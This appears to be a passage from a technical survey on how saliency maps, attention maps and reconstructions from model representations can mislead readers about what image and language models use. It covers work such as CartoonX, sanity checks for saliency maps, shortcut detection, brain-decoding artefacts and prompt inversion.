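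Kolek, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Cartoon Explanations of Image Classifiers*, use wavelets, a standard way of building an image from patterns of different sizes. A few large patterns can cover a smooth area, while edges and texture need many small ones. Their method, CartoonX, gives each pattern's coefficient in the list h a mask value m between 0 and 1, and searches for the mask that minimises

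E[d(f(x), f(y))] + λ‖m‖₁, where y = W⁻¹(m ⊙ h + (1 − m) ⊙ v)

The random noise v replaces whatever the mask removes, and W⁻¹ turns the coefficients back into an image. The first term measures how much the output changes, and λ sets the penalty for each component kept.

CartoonX penalizes fine detail, so any that remains was probably important to the classifier. In a photograph labelled "basketball", it keeps the player and the basket sharp and blurs the crowd. The blurred areas could still have affected the classification, because the blur itself may help preserve the label. The final picture is also in shades of grey, so it can't show whether colour mattered.

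CartoonX is most interesting when the classifier is wrong. One classifier gave the label "diaper" to a photograph of a man holding a dog. In the CartoonX picture, the man seems to be holding a baby, which suggests that the classifier connected his pose with babies and babies with diapers. This explanation is plausible, but it depends on what people see in a blurry picture. The researchers say only that the picture "possibly" reveals the connection, and they include other examples that they could not interpret.

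A generator could avoid the unusual inputs by filling the gaps with realistic content, but Kolek and colleagues chose noise. If a generator always adds a car to images with a traffic light, the mask can leave out the car even though the classifier depends on it, and a reader would wrongly conclude that the car didn't matter. This is a good reason to use noise, but noise still produces unusual inputs.

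ShearletX, a successor to CartoonX, addresses some of these weaknesses. In *Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation*, Kolek, Windesheim and colleagues (2022) write that CartoonX's blurry areas can be hard to interpret. ShearletX adds a penalty that removes smooth areas unless the classifier needs them, and it keeps colour where it matters.

They also warn that masks can create artificial edges, which may form a pattern that triggers the label but is absent from the original. They prove that their kind of mask can't add edges to an idealised image with unlimited resolution. For real images, they measure how many edges in an explanation are missing from the original. These results make it less likely that the mask created the evidence, a possibility that pixel subsets can't rule out.

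### Marking where information was lost

All of these methods look for what a model doesn't need. Marking what it has lost requires comparing its activations at two stages. *Lost in Embeddings* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) does this for vision-language models, which answer questions about images. In these models, an image encoder turns each patch of a picture into a list of numbers, and a smaller network, the connector, converts the lists into a form the language model can use.

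Li and colleagues trained another network, g, to work backwards from the connector's output to the encoder's features. If z is the full set of features and C is the connector, the loss for patch p is

L<sub>p</sub> = ‖z<sub>p</sub> − g(C(z))<sub>p</sub>‖²

They draw this number over the original photograph to show which patches are hard to recover. In one example, someone asked LLaVA, an open vision-language model, for the fifth number in a photograph. The right answer was 8, but LLaVA answered 18. Several patches showing the 8 were among the ten with the highest loss.

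This map shows something that a full reconstruction didn't. The researchers decoded LLaVA's features from before and after the connector into pictures, found that the outlines looked similar, and called the results inconclusive.

The evidence is weaker than the abstract's claim that areas of high loss "reliably predict instances where models struggle". The researchers used photographs taken by blind people, in which annotators had marked the region containing the answer. For LLaVA, higher loss in that region was associated with more wrong answers, while higher loss elsewhere was associated with more right ones. For Idefics2, loss anywhere in the image was associated with wrong answers, and for Qwen2.5-VL there was no clear relationship.

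They also tested whether the loss predicted how well each model described an image. The table gives the average loss on photographs from COCO, a standard collection, and the correlation between loss and caption quality on two collections. A correlation of −1 would mean that higher loss always went with a worse caption.

| Model | Patches before and after the connector | Average loss (COCO) | Correlation (COCO) | Correlation (Flickr30k) |
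|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 576, 576 | 0.087 | −0.077 | −0.096 |
| Idefics2 | 576, 64 | 0.796 | −0.214 | −0.226 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 576, 144 | 1.069 | 0.001 | 0.027 |

Even the strongest correlation, −0.226, accounts for only about 5% of the variation in rank. Cluttered pictures may explain some of that, since they are probably harder to reconstruct and to describe.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the connector lost the information or the reconstruction network failed to recover it. Their results give good reason to suspect the network. They rebuilt LLaVA's features with a simple network and the other models' features with a transformer. When they tried a transformer on LLaVA, with the same connector, the transformer's loss on one collection was 0.237, compared with 0.050 for the simple network.

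Qwen2.5-VL's loss was 1.069 on all five collections. The researchers had scaled the features to a standard range, so a network that always output the average would have a loss of about 1. The reconstruction network had probably learned nothing useful about individual images, which would also explain why the loss didn't predict Qwen2.5-VL's mistakes.

Another of their tests supports this. They searched a collection of bird photographs for images of the same species, using the features from before or after the connector. From before to after, the percentage of searches with a correct match among the first five results fell from 21.82% to 17.22% for LLaVA and from 30.81% to 25.28% for Idefics2, but rose from 11.74% to 26.44% for Qwen2.5-VL. A connector can't add information about a photograph, but it can arrange the information more usefully. Qwen2.5-VL's connector had evidently kept plenty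 of information that the reconstruction network did not recover.

Even an accurate loss map would show only where information was lost. It could mark the patches containing the 8, but a reader still wouldn't know what the language model received instead.

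## Do heat maps on the original hide what a model ignores?

The word counter's heat map is correct, but it hides that the model ignores word order. Researchers have documented many other heat maps that misled people about a model. These cases have several causes, and only some of the cases result from showing the original input.

### Maps that barely depend on the model

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether heat maps change when a model loses what it learned. They replaced the learned weights of the image classifier Inception v3 with random numbers in 17 steps, from the output layer back to the first, and redrew the maps after each step. A map that reflects what the model learned has to change, because a network with a random final layer no longer recognises anything.

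The maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM hardly changed. Guided Backpropagation calculates a gradient but discards negative values along the way, and Guided Grad-CAM multiplies that result by a Grad-CAM map. Plain gradient maps and ordinary Grad-CAM maps did change.

The result was mixed for gradient times input and for integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a baseline to the input. On a photograph of a junco, a small bird, these maps still showed the bird's outline after several steps. But the random weights had scrambled which pixels counted for or against the label, a change that people can easily miss if they look only at the outline.

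In a second test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks until they predicted more than 95% of the shuffled labels correctly. Such a network has memorised its examples and can only guess on new ones. Guided Backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten zero as positive evidence, so a reader might think the network had learned what a zero looks like.

Adebayo and colleagues found that some of these maps looked strikingly like the output of an edge detector, a program that finds sharp transitions in an image without using any model. They explain the resemblance using a network with a single convolutional layer, where the gradient at a pixel depends only on which units around it are active. Across plain sky the same units are active everywhere, so the gradient stays the same, but at the edge of a bird the active units change and the gradient changes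 with them. Even a network with random weights can therefore produce a map that traces the bird.

Later work still uses the randomisation test, with reservations. *Playing the network backward* (2026) repeated it on convolutional networks and a vision transformer. Gradient maps were again among the most sensitive to the weights, but the paper notes that this doesn't make them faithful. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the test necessary but not sufficient. A method that coloured pixels by an arbitrary formula based on the weights would pass it easily.

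The result can also depend on how researchers compare the maps. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), one kind of map had a cosine similarity of 0.963 between its versions from before and after randomisation, where 1 means the same map apart from its overall brightness. Yet the most important tenth of the patches overlapped by only 10.9%, about what chance would give. RISE maps had a similarity close to 1, but their rankings also deteriorated. Smooth maps can have a high cosine similarity even if their most important patches differ.

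Attention maps have a different weakness. They come from inside the model but may have little to do with its answer. *AnswerMap* (2026) tests them on Qwen3-VL, a recent open vision-language model. The model pointed at objects that matched 800 descriptions, and each map was scored by how often it ranked the chosen spot above a random one. Attention scored 0.380 even at its best layer, below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Occlusion scored 0.649, and the paper's own method scored 0.853.

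That method cuts the image into horizontal and vertical strips and asks the model whether each strip contains the described object. For each spot, it then multiplies the probabilities of "yes" for the row and column that cross there. This gives it an advantage in the comparison, because asking whether an object is in a strip is similar to asking where it is. But this advantage can't explain why attention did worse than chance. On a set of questions about everyday photographs, greying out the regions attention marked changed 3.0% of the model's correct answers, compared with 4.5% for random regions.

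### A shift that cancels out

Some maps do depend on the model but also change when nothing relevant to the decision has changed. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, demonstrated this with simple algebra. A unit in a network's first layer computes wᵀx + b, where w is its weights and b is a constant called the bias. If someone adds the same vector m to every input and subtracts wᵀm from the bias, the two changes cancel:

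wᵀ(x + m) + (b − wᵀm) = wᵀx + b

Everything after that unit stays the same, including the output. The researchers applied this to a network that reads handwritten digits. One version received pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other from −1 to 0. The two versions had the same weights apart from the biases, and both were 98.3% accurate.

Plain gradients gave identical maps for both versions, but gradient times input did not. Integrated gradients gave identical maps if the baseline was a black image, and different ones if the baseline was a list of zeros.

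The same thing can happen to the word counter. Suppose someone adds 1 to its counts for "bites", "dog" and "man", and subtracts 3 from the final score to compensate. "Dog sleeps" still scores 0.5. Before the change, gradient times input gives "dog" 0.5 and gives "bites" and "man" 0. Afterwards it gives "bites" 2, "dog" 1 and "man" 0.5, so the highest attribution goes to a word that isn't in the sentence.

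Kindermans and colleagues then calculated a shift that would make a hand-drawn cat appear in the gradient-times-input map of one particular digit, and limited its size so that the digit stayed visible. The cat appeared in the maps from four of the five attribution methods and baselines they compared. It did not appear with PatternAttribution, which takes its reference point from how the data vary, because adding a constant doesn't affect that variation.

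Gradient times input gave different maps for the two versions of the digit network because zero means black in the first and white in the second. It therefore compares the image with black in one case and with white in the other. Both comparisons can be correct, but readers can't tell from the map which one was used. Guided Backpropagation gave identical maps for the two versions but fails the randomisation test, so a method that passes one check may still fail another.

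### Where the evidence is, but not what it is

Rudin's maps show a different problem, because they highlight the same region for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute". Someone who saw only the husky map would probably conclude that the classifier had recognised the dog. Rudin criticises the common practice of showing maps only for the correct label, because they could look equally convincing if the model were always wrong.

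However, two labels can have nearly identical maps without any fault in the method. Suppose the word counter has a second output, "no attack", whose score is the negative of the first. For "Dog bites man", the attributions are then −2 for "bites" and −0.5 for each of the other words. A map that shows only the size of the attributions, as Simonyan and colleagues' gradient maps do, is the same for "attack" and "no attack". Both maps correctly show "bites" as the most important word, but neither shows whether it counts for or against the label.

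Akhtar and Jalwana (2023), in *Rethinking interpretation*, object more broadly that heat-map methods start from a known label and look for the pixels that support it, so a supposedly perfect map would outline the object whatever the classifier did. In their hypothetical example, a panda on a chair and a queen on a throne have similar silhouettes, and a method might produce nearly the same map for both although the classifier treats the images very differently.

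The objection is fair when people judge a map by how neatly it outlines the object. It is less convincing against methods that measure changes in the output, because these can also highlight things other than the object. For example, Carter and colleagues' sparse pixel subsets for a giant panda included bamboo.

*Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (2026) gives one example in which a vision-language model's attention was entirely on a chair while it answered "No" to "Is there a chair?" Attention was concentrated on the relevant objects in 15% of the failures and scattered in 22% of the correct answers, often for questions that no single object can settle, such as whether it was a rainy day. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives about the same percentages for the older LLaVA-1.5 and suggests that the model found the right feature but its later layers misinterpreted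 it.

*Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) also reports that models often attend to the right evidence and still give a wrong answer. Highlighting this evidence in the input improved the answers, so attention in the deep layers must have contained useful information about where the evidence was. This seems to conflict with the poor results in *AnswerMap*, but that paper cites work showing that only a few attention heads locate objects well. How useful an attention map is may therefore depend heavily on which heads and layers it comes from.

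A heat map that marked the correct location would have been little help in some recent experiments. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) tested five leading models of the time, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, on images of familiar things with a small change, such as an Adidas logo with four stripes. All five answered every question about the unaltered images correctly. On the altered images their average accuracy was 17.05%, and it fell to 1.01% for birds with a third leg and 2.50% for mammals with a fifth. About three quarters of all the answers matched the usual fact about the subject, such as two legs for a bird.

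A heat map that highlighted the legs would be consistent with a model that counted them, but also with one that used them to recognise a bird and then answered "two" from memory. Vo and colleagues could tell the difference because they changed the number of legs and asked again. When they removed the background, accuracy rose by 21 percentage points, so an inability to detect the changes can't explain all the errors.

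### Ignored properties that have no location

Word order doesn't belong to any single part of a sentence, so a heat map has nowhere to colour it. In *Out of Order*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020) found that real classifiers could behave much like the word counter. They tested models based on BERT, an early transformer, and two of its relatives on GLUE, then a standard set of language tasks. They selected examples that the models got right, balanced the labels so that guessing would score 50%, and shuffled the words of one sentence in each example.

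On five of the six yes-or-no tasks, 75% to 90% of predictions stayed the same. On the sixth, which asks whether a sentence is grammatical, accuracy fell to 50.69%. The models could evidently use word order, but most of the tasks hardly required it. One task was to decide whether two questions from Quora meant the same thing. When the researchers swapped two nouns, producing questions such as "How can smoking cancer give you lung marijuana?", 86.90% of the correct answers didn't change.

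Pham and colleagues also used LIME to make heat maps of the sentences before and after shuffling. In the marijuana example, the important words were "marijuana" and "cancer", which looks sensible. On four tasks, the average size of the attributions changed by only 0.008, compared with 0.036 on the grammar task. An average can hide attribution that moves from one word to another, and the researchers used only examples that the model got right in five different shuffles. But those are the examples where the model ignored word order, and a reader couldn't have learned that from the heat map of the original sentence.

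These results are dated, and current language models are harder to summarise. *The Order Effect* (2025) found that shuffling the input almost always made large language models less accurate. In *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) found that the effect of shuffling depends on the task. They had three models reason through problems in writing, shuffled all the words of each model's reasoning, and had the same model give its final answer immediately. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on competition mathematics and programming problems.

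| Model | Maths, original order | Maths, shuffled words | Code, original order | Code, shuffled words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 78.00 | 77.67 | 55.91 | 0.25 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 91.33 | 62.21 | 50.25 | 31.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-671B | 88.67 | 89.67 | 63.48 | 27.21 |

Two of the models did as well on mathematics with shuffled reasoning as with the original, probably because the reasoning usually contains the final number and the model only has to find it. When Chen and colleagues masked every digit, accuracy fell to zero. A program, however, is useless with its words in the wrong order. OLMo therefore ignored word order in mathematical reasoning but depended on it almost completely in programs. A heat map could show which numbers mattered, but not whether the model used the order of the words.

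Image classifiers can ignore arrangement in the same way. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built one that has to. Their BagNet looks at small overlapping patches of a photograph separately, calculates how strongly each patch x<sub>p</sub> supports a class c, and averages the results over all N patches:

f<sub>c</sub>(x) = (1/N) · Σ<sub>p</sub> e<sub>c</sub>(x<sub>p</sub>)

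Here e<sub>c</sub> is the evidence from one patch. Because averaging ignores order, a patch's position can't affect the result. With patches of 33 by 33 pixels, BagNet's top five predictions included the right label for 87.6% of ImageNet photographs. With patches of 17 by 17 pixels, the figure was 80.5%, about the same as AlexNet's.

BagNet ignores how the parts of an object are arranged. Brendel and Bethge point out that an image of five unconnected wheels would give such a model more evidence for "bike" than a photograph of a whole bicycle. Yet its heat maps look like an ordinary classifier's. Most of the evidence lies around the shapes of objects, and for animals the eyes and legs are important, so a reader could easily conclude that the model recognises a deer by how its parts fit together.

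BagNet is the most important of these cases because its heat maps are exact. They show the numbers that the model averages, so no attribution method could improve on them, but they still don't show that the model ignores how the patches are arranged. The maps did help the researchers discover, from the highest-scoring patches, that BagNet often identifies a tench, a large fish, by the fingers of the person holding it.

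Ordinary classifiers can also ignore overall shape, though to a lesser degree. Brendel and Bethge scrambled photographs in a way that preserved local textures but destroyed overall shapes. The accuracy of VGG-16, a standard classifier, fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, while people found many of the scrambled images very hard to recognize. This agrees with the texture-based samples that Rombach and colleagues drew from ResNet-50. Deeper networks combined information from distant parts of an image more than VGG-16 did, so the result doesn't apply equally to all classifiers.

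### Shortcuts that nobody suspected

A shortcut, or spurious correlation, is a feature that merely happens to predict the right answer in the training data. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether heat maps reveal shortcuts to people who don't know what to look for. They trained classifiers to estimate age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays, and name dog breeds. In some training sets, they gave every image of one class a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background.

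The researchers confirmed that each altered model relied on its shortcut by adding the tag, stripes or blur to other images. They counted a model as reliant if this moved more than 85% of those images into the associated class, and as normal if it moved fewer than 10%. They then compared the heat maps with an ideal map that marked only the shortcut. A similarity of 1 is a perfect match, and they treated 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and 0.2 to 0.4 as weak. SmoothGrad, one of the four methods, averages the gradients of several noisy copies of an image. The table gives the results for the hand X-rays.

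| Method | Tag, model relies on it | Tag, model ignores it | Blur, model relies on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.13 |

The maps marked the tag when the model relied on it, but they marked it almost as clearly when the model ignored it, perhaps because a printed tag has many sharp edges. So the maps hid the fact that the model ignored the tag and made the tag look important. When the shortcut was a blurred background, the maps barely revealed it.

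An engineer who doesn't suspect a tag may never look at an X-ray that has one. Adebayo and colleagues therefore also compared the maps of reliant and normal models on X-rays without tags, and concluded that these maps would not alert anyone. Their figures only partly support this. The similarity was 0.75 for Guided Backpropagation, but between 0.35 and 0.39 for the other methods, which is weak on the paper's scale, so the maps did differ. In practice, however, the engineer would have only one model and no second map for comparison.

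The researchers then asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). For models that relied on a shortcut, the median was 4 without an explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad maps. The maps seem to have made people more cautious, but not enough to reject the model. The SmoothGrad median stayed at 3 when people were warned about possible shortcuts. The only group to reject the faulty models, with a median of 2, had received the same warning and used TCAV, which measures how much a class depends on a concept the user names. About half the participants had little or no familiarity with machine learning, so specialists might do better.

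Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the maps contain more information than people can see in them. For each of three shortcuts in simple synthetic images, they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that didn't. They then trained a classifier to tell the two groups apart from their heat maps, and tested it on models not used in its training. The classifier was right 79.9% of the time when the shortcut was a small square in the corner, 83.1% for a stripe and 71.7% for noise spread over the whole image, compared with 50% for guessing.

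The classifier even worked on images without the shortcut, with 83.7% to 90.1% accuracy, as long as they belonged to the class associated with it. This is good evidence that a model's shortcuts leave traces in its heat maps. But the classifier learned from 70 models with the same shortcut, so it wasn't detecting an unknown shortcut. Cardozo and colleagues also conclude that people often can't perceive the information, so a heat map can contain it without making it visible to them.

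### What a better attribution method could cure

The failures under randomisation are faults of particular methods, so they are no reason to stop showing the original. Replacing Guided Backpropagation with plain gradients or Grad-CAM removes the most obvious ones. Changes caused by a constant shift can also be addressed, either by using a method that the shift doesn't affect or by telling readers which baseline the map uses. A more faithful method should also stop marking a hospital tag that the model ignores.

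A better method can only partly solve the husky and flute problem. Maps for several labels, with different colours for evidence for and against each, would expose some of the confusion. An engineer could also change one property at a time, such as removing a region's colour but leaving its shape, to find out what the model uses there. But someone has to think of the property first. The blurred background is difficult for the same reason. Even a perfect map would only highlight the background, and most readers would assume the model was using the scenery.

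No heat map of individual words can reliably show that a model ignores their order. Suppose a second model works like the word counter but gives a score of 0 whenever "man" comes before "bites". Both models give "Dog bites man" a score of 3. Removing words never puts "man" before "bites", so the models also agree on every shortened version of the sentence. Occlusion, RISE and LIME would therefore produce the same map for both. Yet "Man bites dog" scores 3 on the word counter and 0 on the second model.

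Trying other word orders would reveal the difference, but showing it would need either a note beside the sentence or a rearranged copy of the sentence with the model's new score.

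## What a reconstruction proves about the model

A reconstruction can show losses that a heat map of the original input can't. For example, if "Dog bites man" comes back with the same words in another order, the model may not have kept the word order. But to learn about a decision from a reconstruction, a reader has to assume that its details came from the representation rather than the decoder, and that the model uses those details and doesn't just keep them.

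### Details that the decoder adds

A representation z narrows the possible inputs down to its preimage. A decoder then has to choose among them, and its choice depends on what was common in its training data. If it samples perfectly, the probability that it produces a particular image x from the preimage is

p(x | z) = p(x) / Σ p(x′)

where the sum runs over all the images x′ in the preimage. The model determines which images the sum includes. How often each one appears depends on p(x), which the decoder learned from its training data.

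The decoders that Dosovitskiy and Brox trained on greyscale features often coloured grass and sky correctly, but they left some areas grey, including people, and occasionally produced a wrong colour. Decoders for three kinds of features usually agreed on the colours, but all three had learned from the same photographs, so their agreement isn't evidence that the features contained colour.

A picture can also contain information that didn't come from the representation. Mahendran and Vedaldi point out that Zeiler and Fergus's projections of single features reuse positions recorded while the network processed the original image. Some of the detail in those projections therefore comes from the recorded positions rather than the activation being visualized.

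The type of reconstruction determines whether a reader can spot an added detail. Suppose a representation keeps only the shape of a fruit, and the decoder was trained on photographs with equal numbers of red and green apples but only yellow bananas.

| Reconstruction | Apple | Banana |
|---|---|---|
| Average | A brownish mix of red and green | Yellow |
| One sample | Clearly red or clearly green | Yellow |
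| Many samples | Red in about half, green in the rest | Yellow every time |

The single sample of the apple is the most misleading display, because a sharp red apple doesn't show that green was just as likely. The average looks odd, though a reader might think the model represents apples as brown. Many samples together show that the colour is missing from the representation. All three displays fail for the banana. Rombach and colleagues treat whatever stays constant across samples as information the representation preserved, and by that rule this representation would seem to contain the colour yellow.

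### Features that no natural image shows

A decoder can also leave out something the model relies on. If p(x) is zero, the image x never appears, even if it is in the preimage. Rombach and colleagues deliberately exclude unnatural images, including adversarial ones, which contain small changes calculated to cause an error. Mahendran and Vedaldi's penalty for unnatural images has a similar effect.

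This is a sensible way to find out which ordinary differences a model ignores, but a poor way to find strange features that affect its decisions. In Rombach and colleagues' experiment with the altered photograph of a Siamese cat, the decoded images came to look like a mountain lion. They correctly showed how the representation had changed, but the photograph itself contained no lion, only tiny changes to its pixels. Someone who saw only the decoded images would look for something lion-like in the photograph and find nothing.

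The sparse pixel patterns that Carter and colleagues found to be sufficient for a classification raise the same problem. A decoder trained on photographs would probably turn such a pattern into an ordinary picture of the object, and the engineer would not see that a few scattered pixels had produced the label. Weakening the decoder's preference for natural images would help, but it would make the pictures harder to read.

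### Spurious reconstruction from brain activity

Neuroscientists face a similar problem when they reconstruct what a person saw from a brain scan. The scan measures activity in thousands of small volumes of the brain, called voxels. One program translates these measurements into image features, and a generator turns the features into a picture.

*Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues, 2024) examined two methods whose generators also used features of text captions. Both methods worked well on the Natural Scenes Dataset, a large collection of brain scans of people looking at photographs. On another dataset, whose training and test images came from different categories, the reconstructions still looked realistic but were much less accurate. Even when people had looked at simple geometric shapes, the methods produced realistic images that differed greatly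 from the shapes.

The researchers also shuffled each voxel's values among the test images, which destroyed the information about what the person had seen. They generated five pictures for each test image and selected the one most similar to the true image, as one of the original studies had done. The selected pictures still looked convincing. A convincing picture is therefore weak evidence, especially when someone has used the true image to select it, although the methods may still learn something from real scans.

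The dataset made this easier. Its images fell into about 40 groups, such as airplanes, giraffes and tennis, and the training and test images shared these groups. The translation program was a linear model, which predicts features ŷ as a weighted sum of the features yᵢ of its training images:

ŷ = Σ mᵢyᵢ

The scan affects only the weights mᵢ, so the program can predict only mixtures of what it saw in training. Shirakawa and colleagues call this output dimension collapse. When they removed a whole group from the training images, the program often failed to identify that group in every test. *Overcoming Output Dimension Collapse* (2025) found that the collapse gets worse as the training set shrinks.

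A common score can hide this failure. It measures how often a prediction is closer to the true image than to another test image. Suppose the test images fall into k equally common categories. The method has to guess between images of the same category, and between categories it is right with probability q. Its expected accuracy is

(1/k) · 0.5 + (1 − 1/k) · q

With two categories (k = 2) and q = 1, the method scores 75%. With 40 categories, it scores 98.75%, although it can't tell one giraffe photograph from another.

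Shirakawa and colleagues also explain why realism used to be better evidence that a reconstruction is accurate. Suppose one reconstruction in five is accurate, and accurate ones always look realistic. If only 5% of the inaccurate ones look realistic, the chance that a realistic reconstruction is accurate is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05), or 83%. If a better generator makes 95% of the inaccurate ones look realistic, the chance falls to 21%.

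*BrainBits* (Mayo, Wang and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of the brain signal such methods need. The researchers compressed the signal from about 14,000 voxels into 50 numbers, and one method still reached between 75% and 100% of its original scores, depending on the measure. The compression alone doesn't show that the generator invented the rest, because many voxels carry overlapping information and 50 well-chosen numbers can hold a lot of it. The image methods also scored well when the researchers replaced the brain data with random numbers, which is a better reason for doubt.

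Researchers haven't agreed on a remedy. Zhang, Liang and Zhou (2026), in *Seeing Without Seeing*, review attempts to reconstruct images that people only imagine, where nobody can compare the reconstruction with an original. They propose a measure of how much a result depends on the brain signal, but have not yet validated it on independent data. They also propose a ten-item reporting checklist, and none of the ten studies they examined reported every item in a form that others could fully check.

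Researchers can record a network's activations exactly and for as many images as they like, so a narrow or noisy training set is easier to avoid than in brain decoding. But the generator causes the same problem in both fields. Shirakawa and colleagues gave the generators features computed directly from the original images, as if the translation from the brain had been perfect, and the two text-guided methods still produced pictures with the right subject but the wrong appearance. Anyone who decodes a network's activations also starts with exact features. Dosovitskiy and Brox's decoders produced somewhat realistic images even from random activations in AlexNet's later layers.

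### Checking a reconstruction

Researchers can run a reconstruction through the network and compare the resulting representation with the target, which is much harder to do with a brain. Mahendran and Vedaldi judge their images by this comparison rather than by resemblance to the original, because they want to find images that look different but have the same representation.

A match proves that the picture belongs to the preimage, but not that every detail in it came from the representation. In the fruit example, a red reconstruction of a green apple would match perfectly, since the representation contains only the shape. Running the picture through the model again therefore exposes details that conflict with the representation, but not added details that are consistent with it. Drawing many samples exposes these additions, as long as the decoder's training data vary in those details.

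To test whether the representation kept a banana's colour, the researcher needs an input unlike the training data, such as a blue banana. If the reconstruction is blue, the colour almost certainly came from the representation, because the decoder would not have produced blue by default. If the reconstruction is yellow, either the representation lost the colour or the decoder failed to recover it. The researcher can find out which by running the yellow reconstruction through the model and comparing its representation with that of the blue banana. If the two are the same, the representation lost the colour. If they differ, the decoder failed to recover it.

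The same comparison could help explain why reconstructions from the object detector DETR shifted recoloured objects back towards their typical colours. But a blue banana may be unusual for the model as well as for the decoder, so the result might not hold for ordinary bananas. Shirakawa and colleagues recommend testing on simple artificial images as well as natural ones, because a realistic guess at an artificial image is easy to recognise as wrong.

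Another useful test is to give the decoder activations unrelated to the original input, as Mayo and colleagues did with random brain data. If people find the resulting pictures as convincing as the real reconstructions, their confidence in the real ones comes from the decoder.

### Information the model keeps but doesn't use

Suppose a reconstruction passes all these checks. It still shows only what the representation contains. For example, let Φ reduce a picture to two numbers, 0.9 for shape and 0.4 for colour. Ψ multiplies the shape by 2 and the colour by 0, so the score for one label is

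2 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.4 = 1.8

A perfect decoder would show the object in its true colour, because the representation includes the colour value, 0.4. But changing that value to 0 or 1 leaves the score at 1.8, while changing the shape to 0.5 lowers it to 1. The reconstruction is accurate, but a reader would be wrong to conclude from it that the colour contributed to the score.

Whether the model uses colour also depends on which output the reader wants to explain. Suppose a second label gives shape a weight of 1 and colour a weight of 3. Its score is 0.9 + 1.2 = 2.1, which beats the first label's 1.8. If the colour changes to 0, the second label's score falls to 0.9 and the first label wins. So colour affects which label the model chooses, even though it has no effect on the first label's score. The reconstruction would be the same whether the reader wanted to explain that score or the choice of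 label.

Even an exact reconstruction made without a decoder may not show what the model used for its decision. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) presents a classifier whose steps are all reversible until the last, which keeps only the class scores. Just before that step, anyone can run the calculation backwards and recover the original image exactly, without a decoder or any assumptions about natural images. The recovered image doesn't show what the last step will drop. The researchers could also keep one image's class scores, change the remaining numbers, and run the network backwards to get a different image with the same output.

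Ordinary networks keep unused information too. Researchers often look for information in a network by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property from another model's activations. According to *What shapes feature representations?* (2020), probes could predict an object's colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet. The network had not yet learned any task that could use the colour, which shows that information can survive just because the layers happen to preserve it.

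*The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) found that a trained AlexNet's decisions depended more on texture than on shape, yet probes on its convolutional layers identified shapes 77.9% of the time and textures only 65.6%. A reconstruction from those layers could therefore show a clear outline even though the network relied more on texture.

Dosovitskiy and Brox reconstructed a picture of a recoloured apple from AlexNet's final layer, which contains one score for each of 1,000 classes. They tried the decoder with only the five highest scores, and with only the other 995. The quality of the picture depended mostly on the many low scores. The highest score determines the label, so the picture came mainly from scores that had no direct part in choosing the label.

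### When nothing is strictly lost

Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025), in *Readout Representation*, show how much detail about an image can survive when random noise is added to a network's activations. They searched for an image whose activations came as close as possible to the noisy ones. They measured differences by correlation distance (1 minus the correlation), where 0 means a perfect match apart from overall level and scale. In the lower layers of VGG19, a close relative of VGG-16, they could move the activations by 0.7, leaving a correlation of only 0.3 with the true ones, and still recover an image within 0.1 of the original.

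They define a representation by what someone can recover from it, and not by the input that caused it. Its size for an input x is the largest change that still allows recovery:

r<sub>x</sub> = max d(h, Φ(x)), over all activations h from which x is recoverable

Here d is the correlation distance. The researchers attribute large sizes mainly to redundancy, since many activations carry overlapping information about the same image. Assumptions about natural images can't explain the result, because the researchers' search used no generator trained on photographs. Lower layers of the language models BERT and OPT-350m also allowed nearly perfect recovery of text from heavily altered activations, but GPT-2 did much worse. In the vision models, recovery was generally less robust from deeper layers.

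A reconstruction gives limited information about the rest of the model, because very different activations can produce the same reconstruction, and it doesn't show whether later layers would treat those activations alike. An image can still be recoverable from activations that no longer produce the right label.

The argument goes further for language models, because standard ones almost surely give every prompt its own representation. Nikolaou and colleagues proved this and used the proof to build SIPIT, a method that reconstructs a prompt one token at a time. It tries possible first tokens until one produces the recorded activation at the first position, then keeps that token and moves on to the next position. It recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens each from GPT-2 Small without an error. About a tenth of the prompts were random tokens, so the method can't have relied on typical wording.

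SIPIT needs the activations at every position in a layer. The theorem guarantees that the last position alone identifies the prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave efficient recovery from that position to future work. They conclude that when a probe or an inversion method fails on such a model, it is not because the information is missing.

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) extends the proof to the model's output, the list of probabilities for the next token. Two different prompts almost surely produce different probabilities, though the difference may be tiny. The proof assumes exact real numbers, but computers round them. Even so, earlier work has shown that trained models can often recover a prompt from these probabilities.

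"Discarded" has to mean that information is hard to read out or that the model doesn't use it, because almost nothing is impossible to recover once a language model has split the text into tokens. Both are matters of degree. How hard information is to read out depends on the method, since a simple probe may fail where SIPIT succeeds. When explaining a decision, it matters most how easily the rest of the model can read the information out.

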